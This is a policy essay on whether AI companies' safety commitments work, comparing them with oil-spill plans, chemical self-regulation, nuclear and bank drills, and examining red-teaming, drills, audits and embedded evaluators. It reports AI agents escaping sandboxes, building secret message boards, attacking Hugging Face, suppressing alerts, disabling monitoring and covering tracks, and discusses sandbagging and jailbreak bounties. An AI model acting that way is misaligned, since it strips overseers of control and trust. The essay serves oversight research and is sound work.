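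In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky says that people came to see Anthropic's original policy as "binding ourselves to the mast". The phrase refers to Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them. He had his sailors tie him to the mast and ordered them not to release him, however much he begged. Anthropic's policy lacked this safeguard because the company could revise it.

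Karnofsky also thinks that companies that care little about risk and made their commitments to look good will probably abandon a commitment "at the point where it would clearly bite". But he warns that a company can bind itself to something that turns out to be bad for safety. Staff who find a rule unreasonable may then work hard to meet its literal terms while ignoring its purpose.

When a company changes a safety commitment, outsiders will find it difficult to tell whether it is honestly correcting a mistake or backing out because the commitment is about to become hard to keep, since it will offer reasons in either case. It helps to check whether the reasons are new. If they would have been just as good when the company made the commitment, it is more likely to be backing out.

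Schelling also suggested dividing a large promise into a series of small ones, so that each side risks little at a time and has a reason to protect its reputation for the next step. Regular evaluations and risk reports work somewhat like this, because a company that delivers them on time builds a record it would not want to spoil. But that record consists of promises that are fairly easy to keep, and the temptation to break a promise grows with the sacrifice needed to keep it.

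### Plans for spills that nobody could clean up

A company may also break a promise because it never had the means to keep it. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke studied official plans for disasters such as nuclear meltdowns and huge oil spills. He called many of them "fantasy documents" because they had no chance of working but reassured the public and the organisations that wrote them.

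Clarke began this research after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in 1989. In *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, he describes how the oil industry's documents accounted for 4,000 barrels of spilled oil. Skimmers would collect 1,000 barrels, and crews would recover 1,500 of the 1,600 that reached the shore. Most of the rest would disperse or evaporate. The industry therefore expected to recover more than 60 per cent. Clarke would count 20 per cent as a success, and he says no response on open water had ever achieved even that. The planners had applied assumptions from small spills in sheltered water, where a clean-up can work, to large spills with little change.

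In April 2010 a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. It took 87 days to bring under control and released an estimated 4.9 million barrels of oil, according to National Geographic (2011). That is an average of about 56,000 barrels a day, though BP had claimed in its response plan that it could handle 250,000.

A committee of the US Congress compared BP's oil spill response plan with those of ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell. Waxman (2010) reported in *Opening Statement of Rep. Henry A. Waxman* that the same contractor had written all five, and that four of them discussed how to protect walruses, which do not live in the Gulf. Edward Markey (2010), the congressman who chaired the hearing on the plans, said they were 90 per cent the same. If the operator could not control an undersea blowout, BP's plan was to "assemble a team of technical experts to respond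 to the situation", and three of the other plans contained the same sentence. Legal Planet's *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010) quotes a finding by the staff of the commission that investigated the spill that BP had no available, tested way to stop a deepwater blowout except drilling a relief well, which is slow.

ExxonMobil's chief executive told the committee that his company's focus on safe operations would have prevented the accident. He may have been right, but good prevention would not have improved the company's response plan.

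Regulators had accepted these plans. Clarke told Grist (2010) that neither officials nor executives wanted to admit in public how little anyone can do about a large spill at sea. After he gave a talk on the subject, a man quietly agreed with him but added that "we kind of have to pretend" a response is possible.

It is less clear how much harm such documents do. Guillén (2001), reviewing Clarke's book, complained that Clarke wavers between treating the plans as having no effect and arguing that they add to the danger by making organisations less vigilant. Guillén suspected that they do add to the danger. He also noted that Clarke describes several disasters that realistic planning made less severe, so a plan can be useful even if nobody has yet had to rely on it.

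AI safety frameworks are better than the Gulf plans in that they are clearer about their limits. BP claimed an ability it did not have, whereas Anthropic says that its ASL-3 security would not stop a state that set out to steal its models. But some commitments for the most dangerous models resemble the promise to assemble a team of experts. OpenAI's rule for Critical models and Google DeepMind's framework both let the company work out specific safeguards later. Waiting is more defensible for AI than for oil, because a company can stop training a model while it works out what to do, whereas BP could not stop the oil. The advantage disappears if the company keeps training, or if someone has already stolen the model weights.

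Before any oil spilled, a careful reader could have spotted the walruses and asked which past clean-up justified the 250,000-barrel figure. The same kind of reading works on AI companies' documents. In September 2026 OpenAI relied on a safety case that assumed a model could not reach the live internet, although the company's agents had done so repeatedly that summer.

A company that learns from an incident may still prepare only for a repeat of it. Terry Garcia, a member of the spill commission, told National Geographic that the oil industry had worked successfully to improve tanker safety after the Exxon Valdez. It had done much less about blowouts in deep water. AI companies could make the same mistake if they concentrate on agents that escape from test environments because that is what went wrong in 2026.

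### What Responsible Care did

The American chemical industry offers statistical evidence on whether voluntary promises change what companies do. After an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, public opinion turned against the whole industry. In 1989 its main trade association created a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to join. The programme's codes listed more than 100 management practices, but firms set their own targets and graded their own progress.

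*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, by King and Lenox, is mainly about whether such a programme can work when nobody punishes firms that ignore it. At the time of the study, the association had not expelled any member for failing to meet the requirements. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox studied 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms, using data from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each facility's reported emissions by the toxicity of the chemicals, then compared the result with the level expected for a facility of that size in the same branch of the industry. Members of Responsible Care were dirtier than comparable firms when the programme began and improved more slowly afterwards.

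King and Lenox were cautious about the second finding. When they allowed for fixed differences between firms, the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant. Few firms joined or left during the study, so this method had little data for estimating the effect. Members may also have appeared to pollute more because they reported their emissions more honestly. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so it would be misleading to credit a voluntary programme with everything that improved while it was running.

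Later researchers tried to account for firms choosing whether to join. In the working paper *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger argued that this choice could have biased King and Lenox's main estimates in either direction. They also criticised the output data, since a plant whose production fell by 20 per cent might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80. Their method used pressures to join that arose at a firm's other plants. Local politics in New Jersey might push a company to join, for example, but should not directly change pollution at its plant in Louisiana.

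The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants. The working paper generally found no significant effect on pollution relative to plant size, though some versions of the analysis found increases of 7 to 9 per cent. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but neither version found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

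The same two economists found a much more favourable result on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3 per cent. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents prevented per 100 plants.

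The difference may arise because an accident damages the company's own plant, while much of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. Firms would then have good reason to use the programme's advice on preventing accidents, but less reason to spend money on cutting emissions. If AI companies behave similarly, they would probably try harder to keep promises that also protect their own business, such as guarding model weights, than promises that mainly protect the public.

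Responsible Care made third-party certification compulsory in 2005, but Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found that this had no statistically significant effect on how likely or how severe accidents were. The programme may have done more for the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that one firm's accident did less harm to other firms after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. A voluntary programme can therefore benefit its members whether or not it makes the public safer.

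The comparison with AI is imperfect, because each AI company writes its own framework and no association requires it to follow a common code. But the same selection problem arises, because the companies with the most detailed frameworks also tend to have the most capable models. King and Lenox could study this problem only because American law required chemical plants to report their emissions whether or not they had joined. They warned that a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries, and this is currently true of AI.

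### What untested commitments do anyway

A promise can change what a company does long before the company has to keep it. Karnofsky's main example in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is Anthropic's use of classifiers to defend against jailbreaks. These had to work inside the company's products without slowing them down much. Staff had to deal with complaints about blocked harmless requests, decide which customers could have exemptions, and ensure that partners who sold access to Claude ran the same classifiers. Many of the people involved had other priorities. Because the RSP made the goal official, the staff responsible for it could ask these people for help and escalate the matter if they refused.

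Writing the plan down also helped Anthropic learn about its weaknesses without anyone having to attack its safeguards. Before it activated ASL-3, the company prepared a report for its board and the public explaining why it believed it met the standard. Karnofsky, who worked on the report, says that gathering the information in one place gave the company a much better idea of its biggest weaknesses.

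Karnofsky is hardly neutral, but he also describes the policy's drawbacks. He is unsure whether the defence against jailbreaks deserved so much effort. He worries that the focus on protecting model weights led Anthropic to neglect more ordinary security work. He concludes that a commitment works best when it sets an ambitious but achievable target, which the promises for Anthropic's higher safety levels did not do.

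Commitments also help employees who want to object. An engineer who thinks a change is dangerous can point to a rule the leadership has approved, which is easier than asking colleagues to trust her judgment. Karnofsky says that when Anthropic staff discussed loosening the classifiers, people often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next public update. This did not prevent every change, but it meant that each one needed a reason the company could publish.

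Voluntary promises can also become law. Karnofsky argues that governments can more easily require what companies already do, because the companies cannot then claim it is impossible. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes laws passed by California and New York that require large developers to publish and follow frameworks. But Karnofsky did not think that governments had come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards, or a pause in certain circumstances.

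Finally, a published promise lets other people hold the company to it. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of skipping safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex only because OpenAI had written down which safeguards it would use. Waxman could show how badly BP had failed because BP had put a number in its plan. If BP had promised only to respond appropriately, it would have been no better prepared, and its failure would have been harder to prove.

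## Can exercises and simulated attacks stand in for an incident?

OpenAI and Anthropic both once promised to rehearse emergencies. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) wrote that its Safety Advisory Group would call for safety drills "at a recommended minimum yearly basis". Staff would practise default responses to foreseeable emergencies. OpenAI also wanted to stress-test those responses against the pressures of its business and culture, which are the most likely to make a safety commitment fail.

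OpenAI's promise of yearly drills was weaker than it looked, because the yearly rate was only a recommendation and the company's leadership had the final say on whether to follow it. A year without a drill would therefore not clearly have been a breach. OpenAI put its preparedness team in charge of the drills, and dissolved that team in July 2026.

By then OpenAI had already listed "Deprioritize safety drills" among the changes in its April 2025 version, explaining that it was moving to continuous red-teaming of its safeguards, which it considered more durable. But red-teaming doesn't test the people who have to act after a safeguard has failed, as a drill does. It might have found the flaw in OpenAI's package server before the agents did, but it would not have shown that on-call staff would investigate an alert and let the evaluation continue, as they did on 27 June 2026.

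The 2025 framework's only mention of drills is the one that uses the word "deprioritize", which does not necessarily mean "stop". OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes an incident response plan, penetration tests, regular staff training and a review after an incident "if needed", but does not mention rehearsing the plan.

Anthropic made a firmer promise in version 2.2 of its RSP, from May 2025: "We will run exercises to ensure our readiness for incident scenarios." It named three kinds of scenario: a security incident involving model weights, a severe jailbreak or vulnerability in a released model, and a pause in training because a model had reached a capability threshold. Anthropic had therefore promised to prepare for a pause that critics doubted it would make.

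Version 3.4 has no such clause. Anthropic's change log does not mention the removal, but its entries for versions 3.1 to 3.4 describe other changes, so Anthropic probably removed the clause in the February 2026 rewrite. The regular reviews that Anthropic and Google DeepMind still promise can show whether a response plan exists, but not whether staff can follow it under the strain of a real incident.

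None of these documents reports that an exercise took place. OpenAI gave no results from earlier drills when it lowered their priority. Anthropic's log of changes to its policy covers late evaluations, completed goals and new reporting channels between October 2024 and May 2026, but no exercises. Both companies may have held exercises privately, as firms often do with security tests, but outsiders cannot count these as evidence unless the companies publish something about them.

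### Talking through an emergency

The simplest exercise is a tabletop discussion, in which staff hear a scenario in stages and explain what they would do. It tests whether the plan makes sense and whether people know their part in it. For example, under version 2.2 of its policy, if Anthropic could not protect a dangerous model well enough even with interim measures, it was supposed to withdraw the model from customers or, in the case of a security failure, delete the weights. A tabletop exercise could establish who gives that order, how many copies of the weights exist, and whether cloud providers hold any.

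A discussion exercise that goes well shows that participants can give good answers when they have time to think and nothing is at stake. If asked in May how they would respond to agents building a secret message board and finding a way into the company's network, almost all of OpenAI's staff would have said they would stop the run, because the question itself makes the event sound important. In June, the same information reached people who were used to seeing suspicious behaviour in hacking tests.

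A company can also make a tabletop exercise easy by choosing a familiar scenario, inviting the people who wrote the plan, or letting participants assume that every system works. And it can't use an exercise to find out whether its leaders would accept a long pause, because agreeing to six months without training in an afternoon's discussion doesn't expose them to the full consequences of a real pause.

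### Planting a fault

A more realistic method is to plant a harmless fault or stage an alert, then see whether the monitors and staff react. Airports similarly project images of fake weapons onto the screens of staff who check luggage.

In 2025, OpenAI included several such tests among its examples of how to measure safeguards, without committing to any of them. A tester can pretend to be a misbehaving agent, or train a model to be one, and measure what share of the harmful actions the monitors catch. In what OpenAI calls "canary evaluations", a model tries to get past simpler, weaker versions of the company's security controls. If it fails, it is unlikely to defeat the real ones. OpenAI also suggested studying whether people with the relevant expertise understand a monitor's warning and act on it before significant harm occurs, which is close to a drill.

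A good result shows that the monitors and staff can handle the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant, but it is much weaker evidence that they could handle a method of escape nobody has imagined. A company can most easily get a good result by planting faults that resemble the examples used to build the monitor. It can also count an alert as a success without checking whether anyone acted on it, and the events of 27 June would count as a success by that measure.

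### Paying people to break the safeguards

Red teams and bug bounties use real attackers who have permission. A bounty programme pays outsiders for each weakness they report. Both methods measure how much skill, time and access an attacker needs to succeed, which OpenAI calls "success per resources". This is more informative than whether any attack succeeded, since almost any safeguard will fail against someone with enough of all three.

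Anthropic's early results show that when one version of a system withstands simulated attacks, a more practical version may not. In a 2024 trial, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype of its classifiers, and none found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In February 2025, Anthropic put a more usable version online for about a week and invited the public to attack it. Four people got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

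A company can make its safeguards look stronger in a simulated attack by offering small rewards, allowing little time or banning the most effective methods. Anthropic's 2025 policy required red-teaming to show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently, but in a footnote Anthropic left open how many hours testers should spend, what access they should have and what would count as a pass. It argued that the pass mark should depend partly on how quickly the company could detect and fix a jailbreak. That is reasonable, but leaving the standard open allows the company to set it after seeing the results.

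Anthropic has since set a goal that outsiders could check more easily, at least in principle. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic says it will improve its internal red-teaming until that work finds potential jailbreaks better than all the participants in its established bug bounties combined. The policy doesn't give a result or a way of scoring the goal. The scoring matters because if Anthropic cut the rewards and the best outsiders left, the internal team could win without getting any better. For a fair comparison, both groups would have to attack the same classifiers over the same period with similar access, and someone who did not know which group had found a jailbreak would have to rate its severity.

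Such a comparison could also help estimate how many jailbreaks remain undiscovered. Suppose the internal team finds 20 jailbreaks and the bounty hunters find 15, including 5 that the internal team also found. The internal team has found a third of the bounty hunters' jailbreaks. If it has found the same share of all jailbreaks, there are about 60 in total. The two groups have found 30 different jailbreaks between them, so about 30 are still unknown. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake.

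The true number of jailbreaks would probably be higher, because both groups tend to find the easy ones, which makes the overlap larger than it would be by chance. Even so, a company would reveal more by publishing the overlap than by publishing only which side won.

### Using models as the attackers

OpenAI continuously tests its containment by having its own models attack it. These models also try to contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. Models can search for gaps at any hour and in far greater numbers than a hired team, and they resemble the systems OpenAI needs to contain.

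The method is still vulnerable to "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently in a safety test than under real conditions. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists this as a risk that needs more research. A model that held back during a containment test would make the containment look stronger than it is. Even a full-effort attempt by today's strongest model is weak evidence about the next one, which may be better at escaping.

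The events of September suggest that simulated attacks can leave gaps undetected. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had red-teamed its research environments and was investing in automated attacks to test their boundaries continuously. On 20 September, an agent reached a public chatbot through a gap that these tests had either missed or not yet covered.

### Drills that nobody expects

An unannounced live drill tests the whole response at once. The monitors have to detect the staged event, the right person has to receive the alert, and somebody has to decide to stop real work without knowing it is a drill. If the team passes, it has shown that the people on duty that day could handle that event with the tools they had.

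It is also the riskiest method. Staff may shut down something important, or a real attacker may go unnoticed because everyone assumes the alarm is part of the drill. A small control group therefore has to know about the drill and be able to call it off. The company can spoil the result by letting the date leak, choosing its best shift or warning the manager whose work will be interrupted. Other industries have had decades to discover these problems.

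### What nuclear plants rehearse

American nuclear plants have long had to hold a full emergency exercise every two years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission judges the plant's performance, while the Federal Emergency Management Agency assesses state and local authorities. The rules also set time limits that an AI company could copy. Once the signs of an emergency are available, the plant has 15 minutes to recognise and declare it, then another 15 to notify the authorities.

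The NRC has also tracked how often plant staff classify an emergency correctly, notify the authorities and recommend protective measures on time, counting both drills and real events over two years. A plant whose success rate falls below 90 per cent is likely to face closer inspection. AI companies have no comparable record, although OpenAI's targets for alerts would make one possible.

Emergency exercises at nuclear plants could become too predictable. Staff who had learned that every exercise ended with a large release of radiation could prepare for it before their instruments gave them a reason to. In 2011 the NRC required plants to vary their scenarios, partly to keep staff from anticipating events. Plants must now include some scenarios with little or no release and some with an armed attack.

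Since 2005, federal law has required the NRC to stage a mock assault on each nuclear plant at least once every three years to test its guards. Trained attackers try to reach vital equipment and simulate destroying it. In an earlier version of the programme, in the 1990s, mock attackers exposed significant weaknesses at nearly half of the plants tested. Those plants had guards, fences and approved security plans, so the exercises found weaknesses that reviews of the plans had missed.

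Simulated attacks on nuclear power plants probably made security look better than it was. In 2003 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that plants had used more guards during the exercises than on a normal day. Some of the mock attackers had no training in terrorist tactics, and some carried rubber guns. At Y-12, a government nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, guards did unusually well in a 2003 test. The Energy Department's inspector general found that some of them had seen computer simulations of the attacks beforehand, and concluded that the results were unreliable.

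In 2004 the nuclear industry's trade association chose Wackenhut to play the attackers in simulated attacks on nuclear plants. Wackenhut already guarded nearly half of the plants, and critics pointed out that its attackers would often be testing its own guards. The same conflict of interest is stronger when an AI company uses its own models or staff to attack its own safeguards.

### What banks rehearse

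European financial regulators have gone further in keeping defenders unaware of a test. Under TIBER-EU, a framework the European Central Bank published in 2018, specialists first study which criminals or states might attack a particular bank and how. A red team then imitates those attackers against the bank's live systems, usually for about twelve weeks. Only a small control group inside the bank knows about the test. If the red team gets stuck at the outer defences, the control group can let it in so that the test also covers what is behind them.

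Since January 2025, EU law has required this type of test, generally every three years, at financial firms that regulators select. A firm may sometimes use its own testers, but it must use outside testers for at least every third test.

A TIBER-EU test has no pass mark. After the test, the attackers and defenders go through the events together, and the bank writes a plan to fix what they found. The authority then confirms that the test followed the rules, not that the bank withstood the attack. Without a grade, a bank has less reason to hide its failures or ask for an easy test. But the public learns very little, because the detailed results stay confidential. An AI company could reasonably keep the details of a test secret too, but if it published neither a grade nor a count of its failures, outsiders would still have to trust it.

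Bank stress tests are exercises that test balance sheets rather than people. The Federal Reserve calculates whether each large bank would have enough capital to absorb its losses in a severe recession. It publishes the results for each bank, and in June 2022 every bank it tested stayed above the required minimum. Nine months later Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, followed by Signature Bank and then First Republic.

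Silicon Valley Bank had grown quickly and was not due for its first Federal Reserve stress test until 2024. Even if it had taken the 2022 test, its main problem would probably not have been exposed. That test assumed a recession with very low short-term interest rates, while the bank was in trouble because rates had risen and its bonds had lost value. The test also focused on capital losses over more than two years, whereas the bank's customers withdrew about $42 billion in a single day, on 9 March 2023.

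The Federal Reserve's own review, published that April, found that when the bank's internal models showed it was taking more interest-rate risk than its limits allowed, its managers changed the modeling assumptions. This made the reported risk smaller without changing what the bank owned. An AI company could do the same after a failed drill by deciding that the staged alert had been unrealistic or had not belonged in the most severe category.

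### A drill built from the June warning

The alert of 27 June would make a good drill because the hard part was deciding what to do with information staff already had. The design below uses OpenAI's published targets, but other companies could substitute their own.

The control group has one person from security, one from research, and one from outside the company who keeps the log. They choose a hacking evaluation that is already running and attach a simple script to it. The script leaves messages on a shared server, as if agents were talking to one another, then tries to contact an address outside the evaluation's permitted network. The control group owns that address, so nothing reaches a stranger. They use a script instead of an AI agent because an agent might learn the route and use it later.

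This reproduces the network alert that staff received in June. To test the monitors that read a model's reasoning, the control group would also have to insert invented transcripts into the material those monitors check.

One person on each shift, the incident lead, has written authority to stop any run without asking the team that owns it. In June the on-call staff only gave advice, and in September staff were unsure whether to intervene. At the end of the drill, the outside observer asks everyone who received the alert who could have stopped the run. If their answers differ, the company fails the drill, even if somebody stopped the run in time.

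| Step | Time allowed | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| The monitors pick up the staged activity | A limit that the company sets before the drill | They flag either the messages or the outside contact |
| Staff receive the alert | 30 minutes after the monitors flag it | The safety, security and research teams all respond |
| The incident lead clears the alert or orders a stop | 30 minutes after the alert | A stop, because "this is normal for a hacking test" does not clear it |
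| The run stops | 35 seconds after the order | The evaluation gets no further output from the model |
| The leaders of incident response are told | One hour after the alert | They can describe the message board and name other runs that use the server |
| The run restarts | No limit | Somebody outside the evaluation team has approved the repair |

The 35-second figure comes from Control Room, a system that OpenAI introduced in November. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job now needs a number, and the software running the model checks that the number is still authorised before producing more output. Once somebody cancels the number, the model stops responding to that job within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, all requests are refused.

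This should prevent a repeat of September's failure of the automatic stop, but the 35 seconds begin only when a person or monitor gives the order. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test of the system, and no figures on how often it has stopped a job or how many of those stops were false alarms. A drill would test the switch together with the decision to use it. So far, that decision has been much slower than the switch, and OpenAI's responses on 27 June, 19 July and 20 September would all have failed at the third step in the table.

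A team could pass every drill by stopping everything, so the control group should mix in some alerts that staff can prove harmless within the half hour. Stopping one of these runs would not count as a failure, since OpenAI's rule favours stopping when in doubt. But the company should publish how often it happens, because if staff stop too many harmless runs, researchers will press for weaker rules.

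A great advantage of drills over incidents is that a company can hold as many as it likes. With one drill a week, it could get the 29 straight successes needed to claim a failure rate below 10 per cent in about seven months. If one drill failed, it would need 46 drills in total to make the same claim. The drills would have to cover different shifts, teams and types of run, since testing the same engineer 29 times would mostly show that they had learned the routine.

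The claim would also apply only to drills. Staff who face one every week may come to assume that any strange alert is staged, and it is easy to stop a run they believe is part of a drill. Attaching the drill to work that people care about helps, because stopping then sets that work back even if they have guessed it is a drill. The control group should also change the scenario regularly. A company that rehearsed only secret message boards would be preparing only for a repeat of the summer of 2026, just as the Federal Reserve's test prepared banks only for a fall in interest rates.

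A harder version could add the business pressure that OpenAI had in mind in 2023. Twenty minutes after the alert, a senior research manager in the control group phones the incident lead, says the evaluation is holding up a release, and asks the lead to let it run until morning. To pass, the incident lead must stop the run anyway, and the company must let that decision stand the next day.

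## What can inspectors and auditors establish before an incident?

Two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, METR, an outside inspector, published evidence that agents were escaping from their test environments. For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR used non-public information and the most capable internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents broke out of sandboxes, and some tried to cover their tracks.

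Inspectors can therefore find a dangerous pattern before it does serious harm, but finding the specific weakness that will cause the next incident takes a different kind of access. For the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that METR (2026) published on 26 June, OpenAI gave METR remote access to the model and its raw reasoning, and answered a questionnaire. METR could test the model thoroughly with this access and still know nothing about the alert that OpenAI's on-call staff investigated on 27 June. METR was also bound by a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

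### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

An outside reviewer of one of Anthropic's risk reports receives a nearly complete copy and publishes comments on its evidence, reasoning and redactions. Version 3.4 of the RSP requires such a review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that an outside researcher could not judge its conclusions.

Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable. Its chief executive, Responsible Scaling Officer, board or Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors, can declare a report significantly redacted. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request a review of any report, but that review may be private.

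The terms of a required review are fairly strong. The trust must approve the reviewers, who must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct during the review. But they receive the report up to a week after the board does, and by then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. The reviewers may therefore be commenting on a decision the company has already made. Anthropic says it will work towards finishing reviews before the board considers the report.

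Anthropic does not appear to have declared any model highly capable, so the reviews so far have been voluntary. METR reviewed the February 2026 report's section on automated AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including internal tests, monitoring for signs that research was accelerating, and a survey about how Anthropic used its models internally. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company.

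The section contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold the underlying evidence. This points to a gap in the RSP's rule. If Anthropic summarises important evidence instead of blacking it out, the report may not count as significantly redacted, even though outsiders can't check that evidence.

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, published a pilot review of the February report and is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. But SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. A review on those terms would not meet the RSP's standard for required reviews. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio broader publication rights afterwards.

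The RSP's roughly annual compliance review covers less. A reviewer could check whether Anthropic published its risk reports on time, gave unredacted copies to at least 200 employees, and updated its board every quarter on suspected breaches. The policy does not commit Anthropic to publishing the review's result.

This review could still be valuable if it covered Anthropic's promise to keep its practices in line with its latest risk report, or to report noteworthy departures. A reviewer who compared the report's description of the biology filters with the settings on each platform might have found that contractors were working without the filters.

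### Safety cases

A safety case begins with a claim, for example that a training run will not harm anyone outside the company. The developer divides that claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. An inspector can then see which assumptions the conclusion depends on and test the most doubtful ones first. An inspector with little knowledge of AI could have questioned the assumption about internet access in OpenAI's September safety case.

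Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, is examining four claims at OpenAI that fit together like a small safety case. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out the areas they cover:

1. Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' controls.
2. Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
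4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

The third claim depends on the fourth, since monitors could have missed an attempt. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general noted OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Even if Apollo finds no attempts, it should treat the third claim as unproven unless it can establish that its records have no gaps of this kind.

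The main weakness of a safety case is that the company that wants to proceed also writes the argument. A reviewer who only reads the argument can find a bad inference but may not notice that the company has left out a route to harm. To find such an omission, the reviewer needs to see the systems and talk to the people who run them.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much a short visit can establish. OpenAI first invited the three investigators for two days at the end of July. It invited them back for two days in early August, after they questioned in their first report how the company had assembled the data. They returned for two more days in mid-August, after they noted in their second report that the data were incomplete.

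The extra visits corrected at least one mistake. Until the third visit, the investigators thought that "PHASEONE", a term in the agents' messages, referred to a phase of a joint project. It was actually an agent's name, and usually referred to an agent that had organised much of the others' work. In a two-day investigation, they would probably have got this wrong.

Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, as well as the agents' messages. The three investigators did not have time to read all of this, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI,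 used this to question how complete the study was. The investigators had already warned that their data did not capture all the relevant activity.

OpenAI allowed the investigators to examine events from 26 June to 13 July, which included the alert of 27 June. But it limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour, so the investigators could explain in detail why agents joined the attack, but could not determine whether the company had since fixed what allowed it.

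OpenAI did not pay the investigators, but they accepted free use of its models, which they valued at about $400,000. The company could redact any non-public information from their report. It allowed them to quote only thirty passages of the agents' raw reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. However, the investigators had the right to describe the scope and terms of their work. They opened the report by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

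The investigators also acknowledged that METR depends on good relations with companies, and that a damaging report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in. They wrote that this pressure had affected their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although they stood by their substantive conclusions. Refusing payment does not remove the pressure, because METR needs access more than anything else from a company.

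In July, METR had proposed much deeper investigations of the most serious incidents, led or at least reviewed by independent researchers. The researchers would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They might also train a model without part of the data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. According to The Decoder, METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so METR also suggests narrower initial ones to establish the basic facts sooner.

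At OpenAI, such an investigation would have covered the training runs in which agents earned rewards for probing systems outside their task, and whether the planned repairs dealt with the cause. The public has only OpenAI's account of the runs and the repairs. Investigators could use the same methods on incidents that cause no outside harm, and METR's 44 cases suggest that there are many of these.

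### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised to bring in embedded evaluators, who would work inside Anthropic with access close to an employee's. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic has since given six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

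With this access, METR could establish facts that no review of a risk report would reveal, such as when a worrying test result first reached the leadership and whether the company announced it only once the safeguards were ready. It could also check whether engineers had turned off a safeguard that the risk report described as running. METR does not appear to have published any findings from inside Anthropic yet.

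Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But bank examiners have legal powers, while METR can only publish what it finds and hope that Anthropic, its customers or a government will act on it. Even with legal powers, examiners can fail. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, and the Federal Reserve's review concluded that the supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems quickly.

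METR's terms are also the best that Anthropic offers. The company is developing three levels of access, and SecureBio is at the lowest. Evaluators at the middle level will receive more information and will not need approval to publish.

The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a company with which they have other significant business, and Accenture fails that test because of the joint group. Its staff may still do careful work, but a favourable report from them would be less convincing than one from METR.

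### OpenAI's four assessors

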